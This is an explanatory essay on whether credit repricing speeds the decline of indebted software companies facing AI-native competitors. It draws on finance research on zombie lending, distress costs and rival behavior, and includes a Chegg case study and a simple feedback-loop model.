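Some companies innovate more when credit tightens. In the survey that Araujo and colleagues used, about 85% of companies postponed innovation plans during the credit crunch of 2008 and 2009, but about 15% started or sped up substantial ones. The two groups were similar in size and age, but the innovators had significantly more assets.

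Araujo and colleagues explain this with a model in which lenders spend time learning how to value and sell a borrower's existing assets. That knowledge is worth less if the borrower switches to a new technology, so lenders discourage the switch. When the price of the old assets falls, lenders have less to protect, and companies with plenty of assets find it easier to innovate, but those with few lose their credit altogether.

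The survey fits this account. If their fixed assets lost value, companies with few assets were less likely to innovate, while those with many assets were more likely to. But the comparison does not prove that falling asset values caused the innovation, because well-financed companies may have had better ideas or more loyal customers.

Under the model, a squeeze would probably hurt most software companies because they have few physical assets. Their lenders may still become more open to change as they mark down the old business. A lender who values a loan at 60 cents on the dollar has less reason to defend the old product than one who still expects full repayment.

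### Lenders who keep weak companies going

Lenders may extend a failing company's loan, or lend the company money to pay its interest, to avoid admitting a loss. This practice, known as evergreening, can let a company keep its credit for years after it should have lost it.

The best-known evidence comes from Japan after its property and share prices collapsed in the early 1990s. In *Zombie Lending and Depressed Restructuring in Japan* (2008), Caballero, Hoshi and Kashyap looked for companies that paid less interest than even the safest borrowers would normally have paid. They took this as a sign that banks were propping the companies up, and estimated that this was happening to about 30% of listed companies in the industries they studied in the early 2000s. Industries with more of these "zombies" had lower productivity, and their healthy companies invested less.

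A lender can prefer evergreening even when it expects to recover less by waiting. Suppose it would recover $60 million now by selling a company that owes it $100 million. If it waits a year, it has a 30% chance of full repayment and a 70% chance of getting only $40 million, for an average of $58 million. Selling is slightly better, but the lender would have to report a $40 million loss now. A bank that is short of capital may wait to avoid reporting that loss, and so may a fund manager who fears that it would lead investors to withdraw their money.

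Private credit funds can postpone losses with some of the same tools as the Japanese banks, including payment-in-kind interest and later repayment dates. But many of the funds have to return their investors' money after seven to ten years, so they cannot postpone losses forever.

Evergreening weakens the argument that repricing drives incumbents out of business quickly, but it doesn't necessarily help them adapt. A company that gets two more years to repay but no money to improve its product may still lose its customers. Lenders would give it a better chance if they deferred its interest on condition that it spend the savings on rebuilding its product with AI.

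### Spending that investors are right to refuse

Some companies cannot adapt at a reasonable cost, and investors who refuse to fund them prevent waste. Suppose a $15 million rebuild adds $25 million if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. It is worth funding only if the chance of success is above 60%. If the $25 million arrives after five years and investors require a 9% return, it is worth about $16 million today, and the chance of success must be at least 92%. If they require 12%, it is worth only about $14 million, so even certain success would not justify the cost.

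More expensive capital therefore rules out projects that are slow to pay off first. Hartzmark and Shue give the same explanation for why polluting companies keep their old methods. Whether this is good for the company depends on why investors want 12%. They are right to refuse if the project is that risky, but if the rate has risen because a few funds need cash and have stopped lending, they may be rejecting a project that would have paid off.

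Comparing an indebted company with low-debt companies that serve the same customers can help show why it has not done an AI rebuild. If the low-debt companies also decide against one, the project is probably a poor one. If they go ahead and keep their customers while the indebted company cannot pay for the work, debt is the more likely obstacle.

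## Whether customers, staff and rivals react to financial weakness

An indebted software company can fall behind its competitors even if it has the money to rebuild its product. Customers may doubt that it will survive, its best staff may leave, and rivals may compete more aggressively while it is short of cash. These reactions can begin as soon as the company looks weak, which may be years before its loans fall due.

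### Customers who need a supplier to last

In 1984 the economist Sheridan Titman explained why customers should care about a supplier's debts. Anyone who buys a car or payroll software relies on the supplier for later repairs or updates and loses out if it closes, so customers want a lower price from a supplier that might fail.

Suppose a factory pays $100,000 a year for payroll software, and moving to another supplier in a hurry would cost it $300,000. If the chance that the supplier closes within a year rises from 1% to 10%, the factory's expected switching cost rises from $3,000 to $30,000. It would need a 27% discount to be as well off as before. For a screen recorder that costs $2,000 to replace, the same increase in risk adds only $180 to the expected cost.

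Some of the best evidence comes from cars. Hortacsu, Matvos and colleagues (2013), in *Indirect Costs of Financial Distress in Durable Goods Industries*, studied used cars at wholesale auctions. When credit default swaps on a manufacturer became more expensive, its cars sold for less, especially those with many years of use left. The manufacturer's troubles could not have made a finished car worse, so buyers were probably worried about warranties, maintenance and spare parts. New car sales also seem to suffer. Huse and Koptyug's *Bailing on the Car That Was Not Bailed Out* compares sales of the Swedish carmaker Saab with those of similar cars, and reports that Saab's sales fell significantly after its insolvency filing.

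*Indirect Costs of Financial Distress* finds that after a drop in local property prices, business customers' purchases from distressed suppliers fell by an additional 13%. The drop hurt suppliers differently depending on their property and their debts. The paper compares what the same client buys from different suppliers, so lower demand from the client can't explain the difference.

That 13% may still overstate what a weak supplier loses. If a client buys $100 of parts from each of two suppliers and moves $6.50 of orders from the weak one to the strong one, their sales growth differs by 13 percentage points, but the weak supplier has lost only 6.5% of its sales. Huse and Koptyug had the same problem with Saab and its competitors, so they calculated upper and lower bounds.

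The 13% effect was larger where switching suppliers was easy, which makes Titman's argument harder to apply to software. The customers who depend most on long-term support, such as those with a large accounting system, also find it hardest to leave. A weak supplier of such software would probably lose new sales before it lost existing customers. The slower sales that lenders described to KBRA in early 2026 would fit this, but sales would also have slowed if customers were moving their budgets to AI.

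Managers may worsen a company's financial weakness by investing less in market share. *Product Market Performance, Switching Costs, and Liquidation Values* models a market where customers face switching costs and managers, when deciding how much to invest in market share, consider the chance that the company will fail before the investment pays off. A manager who expects the company to fail in two years has little reason to offer a discount that takes five years to pay off.

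The main objection is that a default rarely ends a software service. Medallia, for example, kept running after its lenders took it over. Customers can also insist that a supplier deposit its source code with a third party, which releases it to them if the supplier closes. If only one default in ten ended the service, a 10% chance of default would mean a 1% chance of closure, and the factory would have little reason to switch suppliers. It would have more reason if the new owners planned to stop improving the product and take as much cash as they could from the company.

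### Staff who can find other jobs

Shares make up a large part of pay at many listed software companies. If a company grants its staff 2 million shares a year at $100 each, the grant is worth $200 million. At $60 a share it is worth $120 million, and the company has to find $80 million in cash or about 1.3 million more shares to make up the difference. A fall in the share price can therefore become expensive long before the company needs to borrow. Staff at a company owned by a private equity fund may hold options on shares that rank behind all the debt, and those options can become worthless.

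Employees also have a reason to leave before a bankruptcy. *Employee Costs of Corporate Bankruptcy* (Graham, Kim and colleagues, 2019) found that employees' yearly earnings fell by 10% in the year their employer filed, and that the losses over seven years had a present value of 67% of a year's pay. For someone who earns $100,000, a five-point rise in the chance of bankruptcy therefore has an expected cost of about $3,350. That is not much, but it could persuade an engineer who already has another offer to leave.

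*Talent in Distressed Firms* (Baghai, Silva and colleagues, 2021) linked Swedish employment records to the tests of cognitive and other abilities that men took when they enlisted for military service. It found that as a company approached bankruptcy, the most able workers were 65% more likely to leave than the average worker. If 10% of average workers left in a year, about 16.5% of the most able would leave.

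The records didn't distinguish resignations from layoffs. But Swedish law requires employers with 11 or more staff to lay off the newest first, and the most able workers tended to leave before their turn came, which suggests they resigned. To separate the effect of debt from that of a failing business, the researchers used sudden falls in the currencies of countries that Swedish companies exported to. After such a fall, talented workers left heavily indebted exporters but not those with little debt.

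The study is unusually good evidence that debt itself can drive workers away. A software company that loses customers to AI resembles an exporter whose foreign customers can suddenly afford less, so it too could lose staff if it has heavy debts. But the study covers workers in general, not specifically those paid in shares.

A weak company also struggles to replace staff who leave. In *Boarding a Sinking Ship*, Brown and Matsa (2012) studied applications to large financial firms during the 2008 recession and found that greater distress brought fewer and weaker applicants. According to NBER's summary, *Job Applications to Distressed Firms* (2012), the pattern held when they compared postings for the same job, and advertised salaries rose if anything, so the firms were not simply offering worse jobs.

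*Financial Distress and the Cost of Labor* (Pedersen, 2020), however, found in a natural experiment that higher default risk lowered wages. The yearly saving equaled 10% of the company's earnings and a third of its interest bill. Staff who stay may accept less pay to help keep their employer in business. For a company that needs cash more than new ideas, the saving could outweigh the loss of some good people.

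Coding agents could reduce the damage further, because a company that needs fewer programmers has fewer to lose. But it would depend more on the few who understand the product and direct the agents. Baghai and colleagues found that companies whose talent was concentrated in a few people tended to have less debt, as one would expect if owners feared losing those people.

### Rivals with more money

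Lenders often can't tell whether a borrower's poor results come from bad luck or from managers who waste or divert its cash. They may therefore threaten to stop lending if results are poor. Patrick Bolton and David Scharfstein argued in 1990 that this threat disciplines managers but gives rivals a reason to worsen the borrower's results, for example by cutting prices.

Suppose a software company earns $40 million a year before interest and pays $30 million of that in interest. A rival without debt starts a price war that costs each of them $15 million a year. The indebted company's earnings fall to $25 million, which no longer covers its interest, while an identical company without debt would still make a profit. If the indebted company fails after two years, the price war has cost the rival $30 million, which it can recover from the customers it gains.

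Judith Chevalier's 1995 research on US supermarkets found signs that rivals react to financial weakness. After a supermarket chain's leveraged buyout, prices fell in local markets where the chain had few rivals and those rivals had little debt. These price falls were associated with the chain leaving the market. Prices rose where rivals were also heavily indebted, possibly because indebted companies prefer to earn more from existing customers than to compete for new ones.

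Dou, Johnson and Wu estimate in *Market Competition and Shock Propagation* that, across industries, companies hit by local natural disasters cut their profit margins by about 0.8 percentage points, and so did competitors that escaped the disaster. That is $8 million a year for a company with annual revenue of $1 billion. The causes included predatory pricing, companies selling off inventory, and the breakdown of unspoken understandings to keep prices high.

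The competitors' own financial distress also rose, which suggests that rivals don't simply profit from a company's weakness. Chen, Dou and colleagues (2020) explain in *Feedback and Contagion through Distressed Competition* that distressed companies tend to compete harder, which lowers margins, deepens their distress and hurts the rest of the industry. If an indebted software company halves its prices to bring in cash before a loan falls due, even a debt-free competitor may have to cut its prices too.

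AI-native competitors may not care whether an incumbent looks weak. A start-up trying to grow as fast as possible will offer low prices to a healthy incumbent's customers too. A low share price might even deter it. In Subrahmanyam and Titman (2013), *Financial Market Shocks and the Macroeconomy*, privately held entrants learn from the share prices of listed incumbents, so a collapse in software shares could suggest that little profit is left to compete for.

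Weak incumbents can also create new rivals. In *Destructive Creation*, Babina found that financial distress led more employees to leave and start companies. The jobs at those companies equaled a third of the jobs lost at the distressed incumbents. Former employees know the product and its customers, and coding agents let a small team build a competing version much faster than before.

### How AI-native competitors raise money

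AI-native application companies mostly rent their computing power and sell shares to pay for growth. In June 2025 Anysphere, which developed the coding tool Cursor, raised $900 million at a valuation of $9.9 billion. In November it raised another $2.3 billion at a valuation of $29.3 billion. The November investors got about 8% of the company, whereas the same money would have bought 23% at June's valuation.

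Anysphere owed no interest on that money and had no repayment date. A company that borrowed $2.3 billion at 8.6%, the rate the indebted software company paid in earlier examples, would owe almost $200 million a year in interest. A start-up with the same sum in the bank could lose $300 million a year for more than seven years while undercutting established suppliers.

A start-up with a high valuation may still have a higher cost of capital than the incumbent, in the strict sense of the return its investors require. The valuation may reflect expectations of very fast growth rather than a willingness to accept a low return, and venture investors usually want a high return because most start-ups fail. The start-up's advantage is that it doesn't have to pay its investors anything during the years when the two companies are competing for customers.

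Venture money can also stop, because it comes in rounds and a start-up that misses its growth targets may not find investors for the next one. Losing outside funding would do more harm to a company that sells below cost than to an incumbent with steady profits.

Data-center companies raise money differently. CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing power, raised $1.5 billion when it listed in March 2025. That May it borrowed $2 billion for five years at 9.25%, a higher rate than the invented software company pays. Its lenders worry about chips losing value and about relying on a few large customers, not about whether AI can replace the product. The strain on Oracle's bonds and the fall in chip shares in 2026 are therefore poor evidence of what it costs a start-up to build legal or accounting software.

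Financial trouble at data-center companies could still affect application companies by changing the price of computing. If lenders stop financing new data centers, computing may become scarcer, which would raise the start-ups' costs. If too many data centers already exist, their owners may have to cut prices, which would help the start-ups even as the data centers' lenders lose money.

### Chegg

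The study-help company Chegg is a good case for distinguishing customers who leave for a better product from those who leave because the supplier looks weak. Its subscribers fell from about 8.2 million in 2022 to 7.7 million in 2023 and 6.6 million in 2024. On May 2, 2023, its shares lost almost half their value after its chief executive said that ChatGPT was slowing its growth in new customers. Students had started to turn to ChatGPT before the shares fell, so investors were reacting to customers' behavior rather than causing it.

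Revenue then fell much faster. Chegg attributed the drop in the third quarter of 2025 to fewer website visits, which brought in fewer subscribers and less advertising.

| Quarter | Revenue ($m) | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | 78 | −42% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 63 | −48% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 52 | −51% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 46 | −40% |

The figure for early 2026 comes from StockStory's *Chegg Earnings* (2026). The shares closed at $1.01 on June 30, according to FinancialContent's *Chegg, Inc. Common Stock (NYSE:CHGG) Stock Quote* (2026), a price that valued the company at somewhat more than $100 million. Bennett (2026), in *Chegg gets NYSE notice after 30 days below $1.00*, reports that in July the New York Stock Exchange gave Chegg six months to get its share price back above the minimum.

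Expensive debt can't explain this decline. At the end of 2021 Chegg owed about $1.7 billion in convertible notes, which investors can exchange for shares, but the notes paid almost no interest. For the second quarter of 2026, Chegg (2026) reported $38.5 million more in cash and investments than it owed. By September 30 it had no convertible notes left and still had $43.6 million, according to EconoTimes' *Chegg Projects Fourth-Quarter Revenue of $38 Million to $40 Million* (2026). But paying off the notes used money that Chegg could have put into new products.

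Chegg's two businesses provide a better test because they share one balance sheet and one share price. If customers were leaving because the company looked weak, both businesses should have lost revenue at similar rates. In the third quarter of 2026, revenue from academic services, which compete directly with chatbots, fell by half from a year earlier, to $30 million. Revenue from job-skills and language courses fell by only 6%. Even if fear about Chegg's survival caused the whole 6% drop, an equal effect on academic services would explain only about an eighth of their decline.

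This comparison is rough because the two businesses have different customers. Students pay Chegg by the month and lose very little if it closes, so they have less reason to worry about its finances than an employer planning a training program does. Chegg described monthly retention among its students as very strong. Its problem was that other students never subscribed, and few of them would have considered its share price when choosing a chatbot instead.

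Financial weakness may have done Chegg some harm through its effects on staff and spending. The company nearly halved its operating expenses in the year to the second quarter of 2026 and cut capital spending by 49%. But it still had some cash to spare, as it spent $1.7 million buying back shares that quarter. A better product took most of Chegg's customers, and its share price fell mainly because of that.

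A supplier of factory software could be a very different case, because its customers need years of support and it may owe six times its EBITDA.

### How large the feedback could be

The argument that repricing speeds up displacement describes a loop. Investors expect a company to lose customers and charge it more, the company loses more customers because it is weaker, and investors charge it more again. In its simplest form:

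d = a + b × s

s = c × d

d = a / (1 − b × c)

Here *d* is the percentage of revenue the company loses for good each year, and *a* is the part it would lose to better or cheaper products anyway. The extra credit spread, in percentage points, is *s*. The coefficient *b* is the further revenue lost for each point of extra spread, whether because the company invests less or because customers, staff and rivals react. The coefficient *c* is the number of points lenders add to the spread for each point of lost revenue.

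A rough value for *c* follows from the way lenders cover expected losses. If each extra point of lost revenue adds one point to the yearly chance of default, and lenders recover 60 cents on the dollar, they need another 0.4 points of spread. With *c* at 0.4, *b* at 0.5 and *a* at 4%, the loop runs like this:

| Round | Revenue lost each year | Extra spread (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 4.00% | 1.60 |
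| Second | 4.80% | 1.92 |
| Third | 4.96% | 1.98 |
| In the end | 5.00% | 2.00 |

In this case *b* × *c* is 0.2, so repricing adds a quarter to the original loss. Most of the increase comes in the first two rounds. If the product were 0.5, repricing would double the loss, and at 0.9 it would make the loss ten times as large. At 1 or above, each round adds at least as much as the one before, and the loop stops only when the company fails or someone rescues it.

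With *c* at 0.4, *b* would have to reach 2.5 for the loop to grow without limit. The company would have to lose 2.5% of its revenue every year for each extra point of spread, which seems too much for a healthy borrower. If a company has little debt, *c* is close to zero because the company can lose many customers without defaulting. The loop is therefore a danger mainly to heavily indebted companies.

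Cheap capital for entrants hurts incumbents mostly by raising *a*, because a well-funded rival can improve its product faster and sell it for less. If *a* rises from 4% to 5%, the final loss rises from 5% to 6.25%. With *b* at 0.5, an outside shock of two points to the company's spread would have the same effect. A policy or loan that made credit cheaper for incumbents could therefore achieve little if investors kept funding their competitors heavily.

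### When a failed refinancing creates two outcomes

In the formula, reactions grow smoothly, but a refinancing either succeeds or fails. A company can therefore have two possible futures with the same product and competitors, depending on whether the refinancing succeeds.

Suppose a software company has revenue of $200 million and costs of $120 million that it can't quickly cut. It has $300 million of debt due in a year, when lenders will lend up to six times its EBITDA. If customers expect the refinancing to fail, the company loses 10% of its revenue on top of what it loses to AI.

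| Revenue lost to AI | New loan available if customers expect success ($m) | New loan available if they expect failure ($m) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 444 | 324 | Refinances either way |
| 8% | 384 | 264 | Depends on what customers expect |
| 16% | 288 | 168 | Fails either way |

When AI takes between 5% and 15% of revenue, the company's survival depends on what its customers expect. At 8%, customers who expect it to refinance stay, which leaves it with enough earnings to do so, but if they expect it to fail, they leave and it fails. If the company owed only $200 million, it would survive the 8% loss in either case, so lower debt or an early refinancing can prevent this kind of failure.

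Share prices could help people form the same expectation about whether others will stay with a company. In Subrahmanyam and Titman (2001), *Feedback from Stock Prices to Cash Flows*, customers, employees and suppliers take account of a company's share price, and each has more reason to stay if the others do. A fairly small fall in the price can therefore set off a cascade of departures. A software platform could be vulnerable in this way because it depends on other companies to build add-ons for it.

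*The Real Effects of Financial Markets* (Bond, Edmans and Goldstein, 2012) reviews research on how trading between investors affects what companies do. Customers, employees, lenders and managers can learn from share prices, because prices combine the knowledge of many investors. But prices can also mislead them. For example, if funds have to sell shares to raise cash, a customer may mistake the resulting fall in the share price for bad news about the company.

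One model produces a run by investors. Normally, when some investors sell, the lower price encourages others to buy. But if lenders use the share price to decide how much to lend, selling reduces the company's funding and therefore its real value. Each sale then gives the remaining shareholders more reason to sell.

Low share prices can also prompt others to fix a struggling company. Bond and colleagues describe directors who replace a poor manager, and funds that buy a struggling company and improve it. In one study they cite, takeover bids became more likely when investors withdrew money from mutual funds and share prices fell as a result. Takeovers may be a less reliable remedy for indebted software companies in 2026, because their natural buyers often had similar problems.

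A low share price alone did not set off a self-fulfilling decline at CrowdStrike, whose shares recovered within months. Self-fulfilling failure seems most plausible where AI is already doing moderate damage, a large loan is coming due, and customers can see both the damage and the loan. Customers of privately owned companies may not have this information, since many of these companies publish no accounts.

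### The missing estimate

No study has measured *b* for software companies. The closest figure is the 13% for business customers, but the study's summary relates it to a fall in property prices rather than a wider credit spread. If that fall were equivalent to a 20-point wider spread, *b* would be about 0.65, and with *c* at 0.4 the loop would add about a third to the original loss. If it were equivalent to a five-point wider spread, *b* would be 2.6 and each round of losses would be larger than the last.

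The second case is probably too pessimistic. Some of the 13% reflects orders that moved to healthier suppliers, and the calculation treats a single drop in purchases as if it recurred every year. Business software is also harder to replace than many manufactured parts. But the gap between the two cases means that theory alone can't show whether repricing matters a little or a lot.

None of the other estimates measures how many customers a financially weak firm loses. Hortacsu and colleagues relate manufacturers' default risk to the price of used cars. Baghai and colleagues measure staff departures, whose effect on later sales is unknown. Dou and colleagues found a 0.8-point fall in profit margins after natural disasters.

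It is also hard to tell whether a falling share price drives customers away, because bad news about a product can cause both. Bond and colleagues warn that a link between share prices and investment likewise does not show which caused the other. They discuss an older study in which a typical difference in three-year share returns went with 31% more growth in investment. Company results already accounted for most of the investment growth that returns could explain, so the link may partly reflect those results rather than an effect of share prices.

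A convincing study of software would need something that weakened some suppliers but not their products. Loan repayment dates could serve here too. The comparison between software companies with loans due in spring 2026 and those with loans due in 2029 could measure lost customers as well as AI spending, if researchers had payment records from companies that buy from both groups:

change in a customer's spending = b × (rise in the supplier's spread due to its repayment date) + customer effect + product effect

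The customer effect would control for cuts that a customer made to all its software, and the product effect for the spread of AI tools that replace a whole category. The records would also show what customers bought instead. If customers left suppliers with loans due in 2026 for similar suppliers with more time to repay, they were probably worried about financial weakness. If both groups of suppliers lost the same share of their sales to AI tools, repricing had little to do with those losses.
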